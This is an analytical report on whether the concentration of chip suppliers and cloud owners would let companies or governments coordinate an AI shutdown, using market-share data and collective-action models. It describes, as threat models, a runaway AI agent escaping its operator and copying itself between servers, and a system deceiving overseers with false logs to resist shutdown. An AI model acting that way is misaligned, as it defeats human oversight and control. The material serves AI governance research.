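# Semiconductor and cloud market concentration as an aid to coordinated AI shutdown

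## What would be cut off, and why might a small number of suppliers help?

Advanced AI runs on specialized chips, which data centers hold by the thousand. Very few companies make those chips and the equipment used to manufacture them, and a few others own most of the data centers. Several researchers in AI governance, the study of how to set and enforce rules for AI, see this concentration as a possible safeguard, though economists usually treat market concentration as a problem. If an AI system became dangerous, or if governments decided that AI development had to stop, only a small group of companies would need to withhold chips, manufacturing equipment and access to data centers.

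In a coordinated shutdown, several companies or governments jointly withdraw the chips, computing or services that an AI system needs to run or grow. The cut-off coalition is the group of companies and governments whose joint refusal would be enough. Who belongs in it depends on what they want to stop, and writers use words like "halt" and "shutdown" to mean at least three different things.

### Three aims

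The narrowest aim is to stop one runaway system, such as an AI agent that has escaped its operator's control and is running on rented servers. Somebody has to find those servers and switch them off, probably within hours or days. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) discuss this "emergency shutdown" in its own appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, separately from the slower measures in the rest of the paper. They think it is fairly straightforward technically if the system has stayed inside data centers, but they are unsure that anyone could do it if copies have spread to personal computers.

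Halting the training of stronger systems would leave existing AI products running. The coalition would instead deny developers the very large blocks of computing they need to train a more capable successor. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty for this purpose, led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. To make the ban enforceable, it would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is a common unit for adding up different chips, equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data center chip from 2023. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues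 expect that such a treaty might have to last for decades.

Stopping AI computing generally means powering down the chips, whatever they are running. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reserves this as a last resort for states that cannot trust each other's monitoring. Each side would disconnect its chips and let the other side's inspectors confirm that they are off. The technical advantage is that nobody has to tell a dangerous workload from an ordinary one, but people would lose everything they use AI for.

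These aims call for different coalitions. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes six escalating responses to a single out-of-control system in the United States, from closer monitoring to cutting the electricity. They would require action by AI developers, the firms that deploy their models, cloud providers, data center operators, internet carriers and, at the end of the scale, utilities, grid operators and the government. None of the six involves a chip maker. That makes sense, since a company that builds chip-making machines can do nothing about an agent already running on a rented server. Its refusal to supply those machines would instead affect what others can build in later years.

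### From lithography machine to data center

An AI accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, such as an Nvidia data center GPU or a Google TPU. Nvidia designs its own accelerators, and Google designs its with the chip designer Broadcom. Both companies have their chips made by a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all leading accelerators.

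TSMC starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds up circuits on it layer by layer. It prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The work takes place in clean rooms because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. A new fabrication plant, or fab, takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The finished wafer is cut into logic dies, the small pieces of silicon that do the computing.

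A logic die is of little use if data reach it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make HBM, and they also supply the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. The two products compete for the same factories, and a gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Advanced packaging then joins the logic dies and memory stacks into one working unit. The dominant process is TSMC's CoWoS (short for "chip on wafer on substrate"), and nearly every major AI chip depends on it. TSMC also fabricates logic dies, so counting the firms at each step separately would overstate how many would have to refuse.

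More companies are involved in the supply chain after packaging. Server makers mount the accelerators in machines, eight to a unit in Nvidia's DGX line, and data center operators install these in large numbers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. The biggest owners are the hyperscalers, here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and most AI developers rent their computing from companies like these. But smaller firms, universities and governments own accelerators too, and no single company is the only source of data center computing in the way that ASML is the only source of the machines foundries use to print their finest patterns.

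A chokepoint is a stage of supply that nobody can bypass and that one or a few suppliers control. EUV machines, leading-edge fabrication, HBM and advanced packaging are currently chokepoints, but server assembly is not. A chokepoint lasts until another supplier can replace one that refuses to supply.

### Flow and stock, training and inference

The manufacturing chokepoints control only the flow of new accelerators, not the installed stock, which is all the accelerators customers have already received, whether running, idle or in a warehouse. If TSMC and the memory makers stopped work tomorrow, the accelerators already in data centers would keep computing. If only ASML stopped selling, the effect would take even longer to appear, because TSMC would keep making chips on the machines it already owns.

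In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) distinguish between controlling new chip production and controlling existing chips. They argue that, in the worst case, governments could halt new production outright because so few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers exist. Chips already in circulation are harder to control because someone has to find them first. The paper cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Barnett also considers tracking new production much easier than tracking chips that manufacturers have already sold.

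Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips will still matter even if output grows so fast that new chips soon outnumber them many times over, because risk depends on the absolute number of chips outside control, not their share of the total. They seem right, since a hidden cluster large enough to train a dangerous model could still train one after the rest of the world had bought ten times as many chips.

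The other distinction is between training and inference. Training produces a model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Inference runs the finished model. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for training but can then run on a single cluster of only a few. Epoch AI's 20.2 million chips would fill about two hundred clusters of 100,000, ignoring differences between chips. Ending new chip production would therefore not end training by itself, but it would limit developers to sharing the existing chips. That would constrain an industry that has relied on each generation of models using far more computing than the last.

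Each copy of a model needs few chips to run, but inference takes up most AI computing because popular services run many copies for millions of users. Sastry and colleagues cite older estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that put inference at 80 to 90 percent of the total. A few cloud companies could therefore cut off most of a chatbot's users, but a copy could still run on hardware that none of them owns. Such a copy is not hard to make, because the weights of the leading open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

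### The case from concentration

Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang with raising the governance role of computing power as early as 2018, but their own paper, written by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities, is the fullest early statement of the case. It starts from the ingredients of AI: data, algorithms and computing power. Once data and algorithms are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, however, is a physical object that only one user can occupy at a time. It is also what economists call excludable, meaning that whoever holds it can shut a user out, in the crudest case by unplugging it. Chips are also easy to count, and big clusters of them are hard to hide.

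When only a few firms make accelerators, an authority has to watch or persuade just those firms, rather than a thousand. Concentration also makes a supplier's refusal last longer, because a shortage does not quickly bring in new producers. EUV machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a customer whom ASML turned away could not order from someone else or build a substitute within a year or two.

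Sastry and colleagues want governments to use this to see who is training what, steer computing toward beneficial projects and enforce rules, with a complete cut-off as the most extreme form of enforcement. They describe one case that resembles a cut-off by companies. If investigators could trace harmful output to a particular model, regulators could work with the cloud provider to shut the system down at once, much as authorities now take down the servers behind websites that sell illegal drugs. The main difficulty, which they also describe, is that individual copies of a model run on so little computing that finding all of them would be extremely hard. They conclude that rules on deployment would not be enough without rules on development.

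Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that it "would be simple to stop the production of new AI chips". Their reasons are that an EUV machine weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce the supply chain, and that inspectors would have to watch only a few key suppliers. They also think AI chips differ enough from phone chips that factories could go on making phone chips under supervision.

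"Simple" here has to mean that there are few places to close and watch, not that a shutdown would be cheap or politically easy. The supplement presents its proposals as first drafts from people who are not experts in international law. AI accelerators share fabs and memory plants with consumer electronics, so inspectors could not just close these facilities. They would have to separate permitted output from forbidden output for as long as the ban lasted. The supplement is more cautious about chips that already exist, and calls monitoring them a challenge that governments could meet. Its confident claim that states could find every relevant data center holds only while training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips.

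Barnett and colleagues apply the same idea in a plan for a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips. The plan is attractive because rivals could check on one another using satellite images of the fabs and readings of their electricity use, without inspecting anyone's software. They suggest that it might delay dangerous AI by decades without any control over existing chips. This assumes that the computing needed for dangerous AI does not exist yet, an assumption that holds only for a short time. In 2025 they cited a forecast that AI computing would grow tenfold within two years, and most of that time has passed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds a longer-term worry that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated.

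The agreement among these writers is also weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests, because Barnett, Scher, Abecassis, Yudkowsky and Soares all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Sastry and colleagues, and Koopmanschap and Barten, are outside that group and also concluded that controlling new production is feasible, which makes that conclusion somewhat more credible.

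However, nearly all of them describe governments halting development. Governments can pass laws, send inspectors and threaten sanctions, and in these plans they act before the dangerous system exists. Companies trying to cut off an AI that is already loose would have only contracts and off-switches, and very little time. They would first have to agree that something had gone wrong. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could work against that agreement by feeding its operators false logs or deceiving the people who would order the shutdown. Barnett thinks a dangerous system that can copy itself from server to server would be extraordinarily difficult to shut down, even with measures as drastic as electromagnetic pulses. We can therefore infer very little about cutting off a loose AI from the evidence that chip production is easy to stop.

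Concentration helps with either task only if two conditions hold. The coalition must be small enough to reach agreement in the time it has, and what lies outside it must not be enough to defeat its purpose. Any second source would be outside it, as would the residual compute, which is the part of the installed stock that its members cannot switch off. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of its 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave something like a million unaccounted for. If those million chips sat in small lots in many countries, training a frontier model on them would be awkward, but a runaway system would need only a few of them.

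## How few companies control each stage?

Each manufacturing chokepoint has one to three significant suppliers. Later stages have more, but they are still concentrated. Nvidia provides most of the world's new AI computing power, and five companies own most of what has already been delivered.

| Stage | Suppliers | Leader's share | Time to replace the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | Probably more than a decade |
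| Leading-edge foundry | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | TSMC: about 90% of capacity | Several years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with Intel and others on a small scale | TSMC: roughly 90% of high-end accelerators in 2025 | One to three years |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix: 50% of revenue, Q2 2026 | Months for a small part, years for all of it |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | Nvidia: 65.5% of computing power shipped, Q4 2025 | One to three years |
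| Data center ownership | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle and many smaller firms | Google: about 25% of AI computing power, end of 2025 | Days for a small customer, a year or more for a leading AI lab |

The times in the last column are the least certain figures in the table. Outside China, hardly any customers have had to do without one of these suppliers, so the times are rough estimates inferred from how long factories take to build, what rivals plan and how fast market shares have moved. Each is for a customer that loses one supplier but can still buy from all the others.

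### Lithography machines and foundries

ASML's monopoly depends on suppliers that are about as hard to replace as ASML. Two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, make the mirrors that focus the light and the lasers that help generate it, respectively. ASML has no second source for either part, so if Zeiss or Trumpf refused to supply it, production of new machines would also stop once ASML had used up its spare parts. Memory makers need the machines too. HBM is so scarce that customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's EUV machines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

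TSMC's share of the foundry business depends heavily on which companies are counted. The Taipei research firm TrendForce put it at a record 72.5 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). In the same ranking, also reported in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026), Samsung had 5.9 percent and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4 percent. Counterpoint Research had TSMC at 73 percent in the first quarter, up from 69 percent at the end of 2024. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects only 44 percent for 2026, but IDC uses a broader category, "Foundry 2.0", that includes packaging and testing firms and companies that manufacture their own chips.

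For AI, the market for advanced chip manufacturing matters more than the foundry market as a whole. Total foundry revenue includes simple parts that older factories can make, such as power-management chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) lists these chips among the sources of recent growth. Leading accelerators need the 3- and 5-nanometer generations of manufacturing. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has 90 percent of world capacity for those generations, with a low case of 85 percent and a high case of 95 percent. It uses a range because analysts' usual figure of 90 percent may include an older generation, 7 nanometers.

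Samsung is the closest alternative to TSMC. According to Zeng, it has a $16.5 billion agreement with Tesla and has won orders for some AI accelerators, including Nvidia's Groq 3. But TSMC still makes the main chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. To move them to Samsung, the designers would have to adapt them to a different manufacturing process, and Samsung would have to build far more capacity.

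### Packaging, memory and chip design

Packaging capacity grows faster than fab capacity. According to Epoch AI, TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Zeng gives a target of 125,000 for 2026. TSMC already knew the process when it made this nearly fivefold expansion, so a newcomer would probably expand more slowly.

Demand has grown even faster, giving rivals an opening. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, forecast that about 8 percent of high-end accelerators would use "CoWoS-like" packaging in 2025, apparently from firms other than TSMC. By August 2026 TSMC had no spare CoWoS capacity, and some work was reportedly going to Intel's plants in Malaysia, according to TrendForce News' *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026). Intel wants to produce its own alternative,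 EMIB-T, in high volume for customers in 2027, but TrendForce cautions that nobody has yet fully shown how well it performs at scale. Two contract packaging firms, SPIL and Amkor, have also picked up orders, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*. Packaging may therefore be the first manufacturing chokepoint to get a working second source, though customers using it would usually still need TSMC's logic dies.

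SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15 percent. Samsung may since have taken the lead. Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports that the broker Bernstein estimates third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein based these estimates on South Korean export statistics, not company accounts.

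The market leader can change within months, but the same three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply everyone. Customers would struggle to switch supplier because all three have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. A buyer refused by SK Hynix would have to outbid another customer for Samsung's or Micron's output.

Customers seem to have more choice among accelerator designers. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and China's Huawei 132,000, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. The data appear to come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which covers these five designers but leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI says those two programs produce far fewer chips than Google's or Amazon's. A customer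 could switch from Nvidia to AMD by rewriting some software and waiting in a queue, but would still depend on TSMC, as would anyone using Google's or Amazon's chips.

### Measuring concentration

The concentration ratio, one of economists' two standard measures of concentration, adds up the market shares of the largest firms, usually the top three or four. Three companies supply all HBM, so the three-firm ratio is always 100 percent however they divide the market, and it does not reflect Samsung's gains.

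The Herfindahl index can. It squares every firm's share and adds up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first firm's share as a fraction, s₂ is the second's, and so on. Squaring the shares gives big firms extra weight. A monopoly has an index of 1. If n firms are the same size, each has a share of 1/n, and the index is n × (1/n)² = 1/n. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives an effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration.

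Counterpoint's rounded HBM shares for the second quarter of 2026 add up to 101 percent. Dividing each by 1.01 gives 0.495 for SK Hynix, 0.327 for Samsung and 0.178 for Micron. Their squares are 0.245, 0.107 and 0.032, which add up to 0.384. One divided by 0.384 is 2.6, so the three firms are about as concentrated as 2.6 equal ones. A year earlier, with shares of 64, 15 and 21 percent, the sum of squares was 0.476 and the effective number of firms was 2.1, so HBM became noticeably less concentrated over the year even though it gained no new suppliers.

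The same calculation gives about 2.1 effective firms for accelerator design, 1.9 for all foundry revenue, and 1.2 for leading-edge wafers if TSMC has 90 percent of that market. All of these markets are far more concentrated than the threshold for "highly concentrated" in the 2023 US merger guidelines, which is a sum of squared market shares above 0.18 (1,800 on the regulators' scale), or fewer than about 5.6 effective firms.

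Regulators use the index to judge whether firms could raise prices, and it is a poorer guide to whether they could cut somebody off. A coalition trying to stop the supply of HBM would need all three makers. A plain count of suppliers shows this better than the index, whose effective number of 2.6 might suggest that two could be enough. The five designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If SK Hynix and Samsung refused to supply HBM and Micron did not, Micron alone could support about 800,000 H100-equivalents every three months, assuming that its 18 percent of HBM revenue corresponds to 18 percent of the memory needed for a similar output. That is nearly as much as CoreWeave, the largest specialist AI cloud company, had accumulated by the end of 2025.

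### Dependence on one irreplaceable part

A market share also describes only one stage, but making an accelerator requires every stage. The scarcest input limits how many accelerators can be finished, so extra logic dies cannot make up for missing memory.

The shortages of the past two years followed this pattern. According to Epoch AI, packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, and then HBM did. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's HBM in 2025 but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. These companies could have outbid phone makers for more wafers, but they could not have made many more accelerators without more memory and packaging.

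The OECD has argued that overall market shares can understate dependence on an irreplaceable input. ASML, the clearest example, receives a minority of the world's spending on chip-making equipment, yet no leading-edge fab can work without its machines. Memory is another example. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had only 25 percent of revenue in DRAM, the broader category of working memory that includes HBM, while Samsung had 38 percent and China's CXMT had 10 percent. By those figures DRAM has about 3.6 effective firms, but CXMT does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM table, so judging AI's memory supply by the DRAM market would mean counting a supplier that could not help.

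By the same estimates, a refusal would do the least damage outside AI if it came from the makers of HBM or CoWoS, because almost all of their HBM and CoWoS output goes into AI chips. (One Epoch AI estimate puts the four designers' share of CoWoS at over 90 percent for 2025, and another puts it at 80 to 85 percent by the end of that year.) Most leading-edge wafers, by contrast, go into phones, computers and networking equipment. An HBM maker that stopped serving AI could also keep many of its production lines busy. When technical problems delayed SK Hynix's newest HBM in 2026, the company moved some capacity to ordinary server and low-power memory, as Kwon reports from TrendForce's analysis.

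One 2025 estimate puts the number of factories that make AI chips at fewer than 20, which is several times the number of companies running them. For a voluntary refusal, the number of companies matters more, because a company's board can stop all of its plants with one decision. Inspectors, however, have to visit every plant. Location also matters, because a government can close the plants of several firms on its own territory. Bernstein could estimate the HBM revenue of both Korean companies from regional exports because their production is concentrated in a few provinces. Another TSMC fab in Taiwan would add a site to inspect without adding a company to persuade, while a TSMC fab in Arizona also gives the US government direct authority over a site.

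### Who owns the chips

Most public estimates of who owns the world's accelerators come from Epoch AI. It estimates that the five hyperscalers together held 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google's own TPUs accounted for about 4 million of those. All Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent of the world total.

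Nobody publishes a register of chips, so Epoch AI has to reconstruct these figures. It first estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mostly by dividing reported revenue by an estimated average price. Then it assigns the chips to owners, which is simple for Google's TPUs, which Google kept for itself through 2025, and for Amazon's Trainium chips. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the total, are much harder to assign because Nvidia has said only that its largest cloud customers account for roughly half of its data center revenue.

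To split that half, Epoch AI starts from analysts' estimates and checks them against what each company spends on equipment and buildings. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center sales in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, the share of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centers. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised Meta's share of Nvidia's sales to about 13 percent. It then runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and reports the middle result. Google's TPUs, for example, could amount to between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

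Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier chips, but that figure must be in H100-equivalents if Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world total. The number of physical chips is different, since one recent TPU counts as 2.3 H100s. The conversion uses each chip's top advertised speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. Actual performance also depends on memory and software.

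The 15.7 million that Epoch AI has traced to named owners, 78 percent of the 20.2 million total, appear to belong to seven companies. Five of them hold about 14.3 million, or 71 percent of the total. CoreWeave holds about 850,000, and xAI, the AI company that is now part of SpaceX, holds about 550,000. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the rest into 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million with other owners. Epoch AI thinks dozens of smaller AI clouds may hold most of the Nvidia chips in that last group, and many of these clouds overlap with "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States promote to build national computing capacity.

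The 5 percent figure for China is probably too low. It excludes chips smuggled past US export controls, which Epoch AI separately estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Moving all of these from the "other" group to China would raise its share to between 7 and 13 percent. Chinese companies also rent computing abroad, and the ownership figures include this under the foreign cloud companies.

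Errors in the data can also change the five hyperscalers' estimated share. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected a double count of some of Oracle's chips, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had earlier put the hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds. Adding the million back would lower their current share from 71 percent to about 68, so the correction probably explains most of the difference. Other gaps in the data are harder to fix. The database does not subtract retired chips, though Epoch AI thinks this matters little while the total grows so fast. It also leaves out unsold chips, and some chips it counts may still be on their way to a data center.

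A bigger problem is that the ownership data stop at the end of 2025, because Epoch AI had not finished its figures for early 2026. Even if shipments stayed at their last recorded pace of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter, they would have added about 18 million in the year since then, nearly doubling the world total. The hyperscalers' share may also have fallen. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led the growth in the quarter ending January 2026, and the AI developer Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own directly. Epoch AI estimates that these orders could amount to 10 to 20 percent of all TPUs made in 2026.

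### Owners, users and the cloud market

OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, almost all rented, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Together with Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI, they used about 6.1 million, or 30 percent of the world total. The uncertainty is wide, especially for Google and Meta, which divide their chips between AI research and other businesses. Still, OpenAI's use was about twice CoreWeave's entire fleet, so if the hyperscalers turned OpenAI away, no other cloud company could take over its work alone. But a customer needing only a few dozen chips could probably find them within days.

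Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company rather than the AI lab. This is more useful for a shutdown because the owner usually has more direct control over the power, though some data centers have several owners and a lender may have a claim on the chips.

News reports often quote shares of the general cloud market instead. Those shares measure revenue from all rented computing, including websites, databases and file storage that need no accelerators. Amazon has long led that market, followed by Microsoft and then Google, but Google owns the most AI computing power. The cloud figures also omit chips that companies keep for their own use, such as those Google runs for its search engine. Meta has no cloud business, so anyone who used cloud market shares to decide which companies a coalition needed would leave out one of the four largest owners of AI chips.

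## Does having few companies make a joint cut-off easier to organize?

For a coalition organizing a cut-off, the number of suppliers matters less than whether they can replace one another. ASML could stop the supply of new EUV machines on its own because no other company could replace it. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but a customer it turned away could try Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave.

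### The smallest sufficient coalition

An accelerator needs every stage of production, so if only one company can do a stage, it can stop production by refusing to do the work. If several companies can do that work, all of them have to refuse, because a customer turned away by one can go to another. Reliability engineers use the same reasoning to find a machine's "minimal cut set", the smallest group of parts whose failure stops it.

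Counting the products on sale can be misleading. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several competing AI models may all depend on one cloud company or one chip supplier.

A coalition is large enough if the capacity outside it is too small to support the activity it wants to prevent. ASML could cut off the supply of new EUV machines on its own, and so could Zeiss or Trumpf, though more slowly. Cutting off HBM would require all three makers, because any one of them could keep some accelerator production going.

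Among foundries, TSMC alone would probably be enough for the first few years of a cut-off, but a longer halt would need Samsung and Intel as well. By Epoch AI's estimates, the small share of leading-edge capacity outside TSMC is nearly as much as the four big American designers used in 2025. If Samsung and Intel had dropped their other customers, they could have supplied most of what AI needed that year, though only after a slow move to their manufacturing processes.

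For data centers, the coalition must include every owner with enough chips to run the targeted workload. At the end of 2025, a joint refusal by the five hyperscalers would have left nearly 6 million H100-equivalents under other owners' control. Blocking a training run on 100,000 chips would require the cooperation of every owner of a cluster that large, and cutting off a rogue system that runs on a handful of chips would require almost every chip owner.

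A coalition that targets one developer needs fewer members at first. Epoch AI names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main sources of computing, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. Two or three companies could therefore shut down most of either developer's work. Other owners of computing capacity would then have to refuse the developer as a new customer, which is easier than breaking a contract with an existing one.

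### Five clouds and three sole suppliers

Suppose that five cloud companies can each take over the others' customers, and that each would refuse a certain AI developer with probability 0.8, whatever the others did. The chance that all five refuse is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

If three sole suppliers, such as Zeiss, Trumpf and ASML, each independently have a 0.8 probability of refusing, the chance that none of them refuses is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Production continues only in that case. The chance that at least one refuses is about 0.99.

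Nobody knows how likely any of these companies is to refuse, so 0.8 is only an illustration. But the gap between the two arrangements is large for most values. For a 90 percent chance of a complete refusal, each of the five clouds would have to be 98 percent likely to refuse, while each of three sole suppliers would have to be only 54 percent likely.

Mistakes by sole suppliers also do more harm. If each company independently had a 5 percent chance of refusing because of a false alarm, at least one of three sole suppliers would do so 14 percent of the time, while all five clouds would do so at once about three times in ten million.

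These calculations assume that each company decides independently, which is unrealistic. The companies would see much of the same evidence and perhaps receive the same government order. In the extreme case where they all decide alike, the probability of a refusal by the clouds would rise from 0.33 to 0.8, and the probability of a refusal by at least one sole supplier would fall from 0.99 to 0.8.

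Competition pushes the cloud companies the other way, because each refusal lets the remaining companies charge a desperate customer more. Suppose exactly one of the five gave in each time, and each was equally likely to be the one. Every company would still refuse 80 percent of the time, but the chance that all five refused would be zero. So if each company refuses 80 percent of the time, the chance that all five refuse can be anything from zero to 80 percent, depending on whether the companies follow or exploit one another.

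### Olson's argument for small groups

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation of why small groups often cooperate where large ones fail. His theory concerns collective goods, which benefit every member of a group no matter who pays for them. Each member would rather let the others pay. But a member will provide the good alone if its own benefit is greater than the whole cost:

F × V > C

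Here V is the gain to the whole group, F is this member's share of that gain, and C is the cost. In a group of three equal members, F is one third, so a member gains by acting alone if V is more than three times C. In a group of a thousand, V would have to be more than a thousand times C. Olson also expected unequal groups to do better than equal ones, because a very large member may gain enough to act alone. The smaller members then benefit while it bears the cost.

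He called the result indeterminate for groups in between, in which no member would pay the whole cost but each notices what the others do. The large cloud companies seem to belong in this middle range.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft already share an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now use it to share information about Chinese competitors that copy their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This shows that rivals can work together, but in this case cooperation protects their profits.

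The companies can also observe one another fairly well. If a cloud company secretly took on a banned developer, it would need to find tens of thousands of chips for it, and others would see that the developer's products still worked. That would be much harder to hide than serving a small customer.

Refusing to join a cut-off would cost the large cloud companies a great deal. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) calculates that cloud computing brought in about 60 percent of Amazon's operating income in the year to March 2025. Most of that business has nothing to do with frontier AI, so dropping one dangerous customer would be affordable, but powering down all AI chips for months would cost far more.

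Most of the benefit of preventing a disaster would go to people outside the group. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion faces a 1 percent chance of an AI disaster that would ruin it. A cut-off certain to prevent the disaster would be worth $30 billion to its shareholders, even though it might save everyone else trillions. If the company were one of the five clouds in the example, its refusal would matter only if the other four also refused, which has a probability of 0.41, so refusing would be worth about $12 billion.

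If the company were one of the three sole suppliers, its refusal would matter only if the other two kept supplying. The chance of that is 0.04, which makes the refusal worth $1.2 billion. A sole supplier that trusts the others to act has little reason to act itself, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. If all three think this way, the 0.99 in the example is too optimistic. Trust has the opposite effect on cloud companies, because each gains more from refusing when it expects the others to refuse.

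Olson also distinguished between lobbying groups, which can usually manage without some of their members, and groups of firms that agree to hold back sales, which almost always need everyone. Any firm that stays out can expand and take the business that the others gave up, so each firm can demand a lot in return for joining. A joint refusal by cloud companies would have the same weakness as a cartel, even if its purpose were public safety.

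He allowed for an exception where the firm that stays out cannot expand cheaply. HBM fits this exception during the current shortage, because Micron could not quickly replace the supply from SK Hynix and Samsung. Micron could, however, sell its existing output to whoever paid most. Among cloud companies, the exception applies when the customer is as large as OpenAI, but not when it is small.

### Conflicts of interest

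The companies best placed to cut off a developer often own part of it. Ramzanali reports that by September 2025 Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI and Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested at least $2 billion in Anthropic and held 14 percent of it. Oracle and OpenAI had both invested in Stargate, a venture to build data centers for OpenAI, and OpenAI had invested in CoreWeave. These holdings may have changed, but by this account every main supplier that Epoch AI names for OpenAI and Anthropic had a financial tie to the developer it would have to cut off.

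Google is in an even more awkward position because it builds frontier models itself. If the dangerous system were one of its own, Google would be both its developer and its supplier, and would have to decide whether to cut it off. Nvidia invests in cloud companies that buy its chips, including the specialists CoreWeave and Nebius. If it stopped selling to them, it would lose the sales and damage its own investments.

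Such ties can also make a company too willing to refuse service. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) warns that AI companies may degrade or deny service to customers who have become their rivals. Ramzanali cites a similar case from a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry, which found that one hyperscaler had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips so that it could serve a large AI partner.

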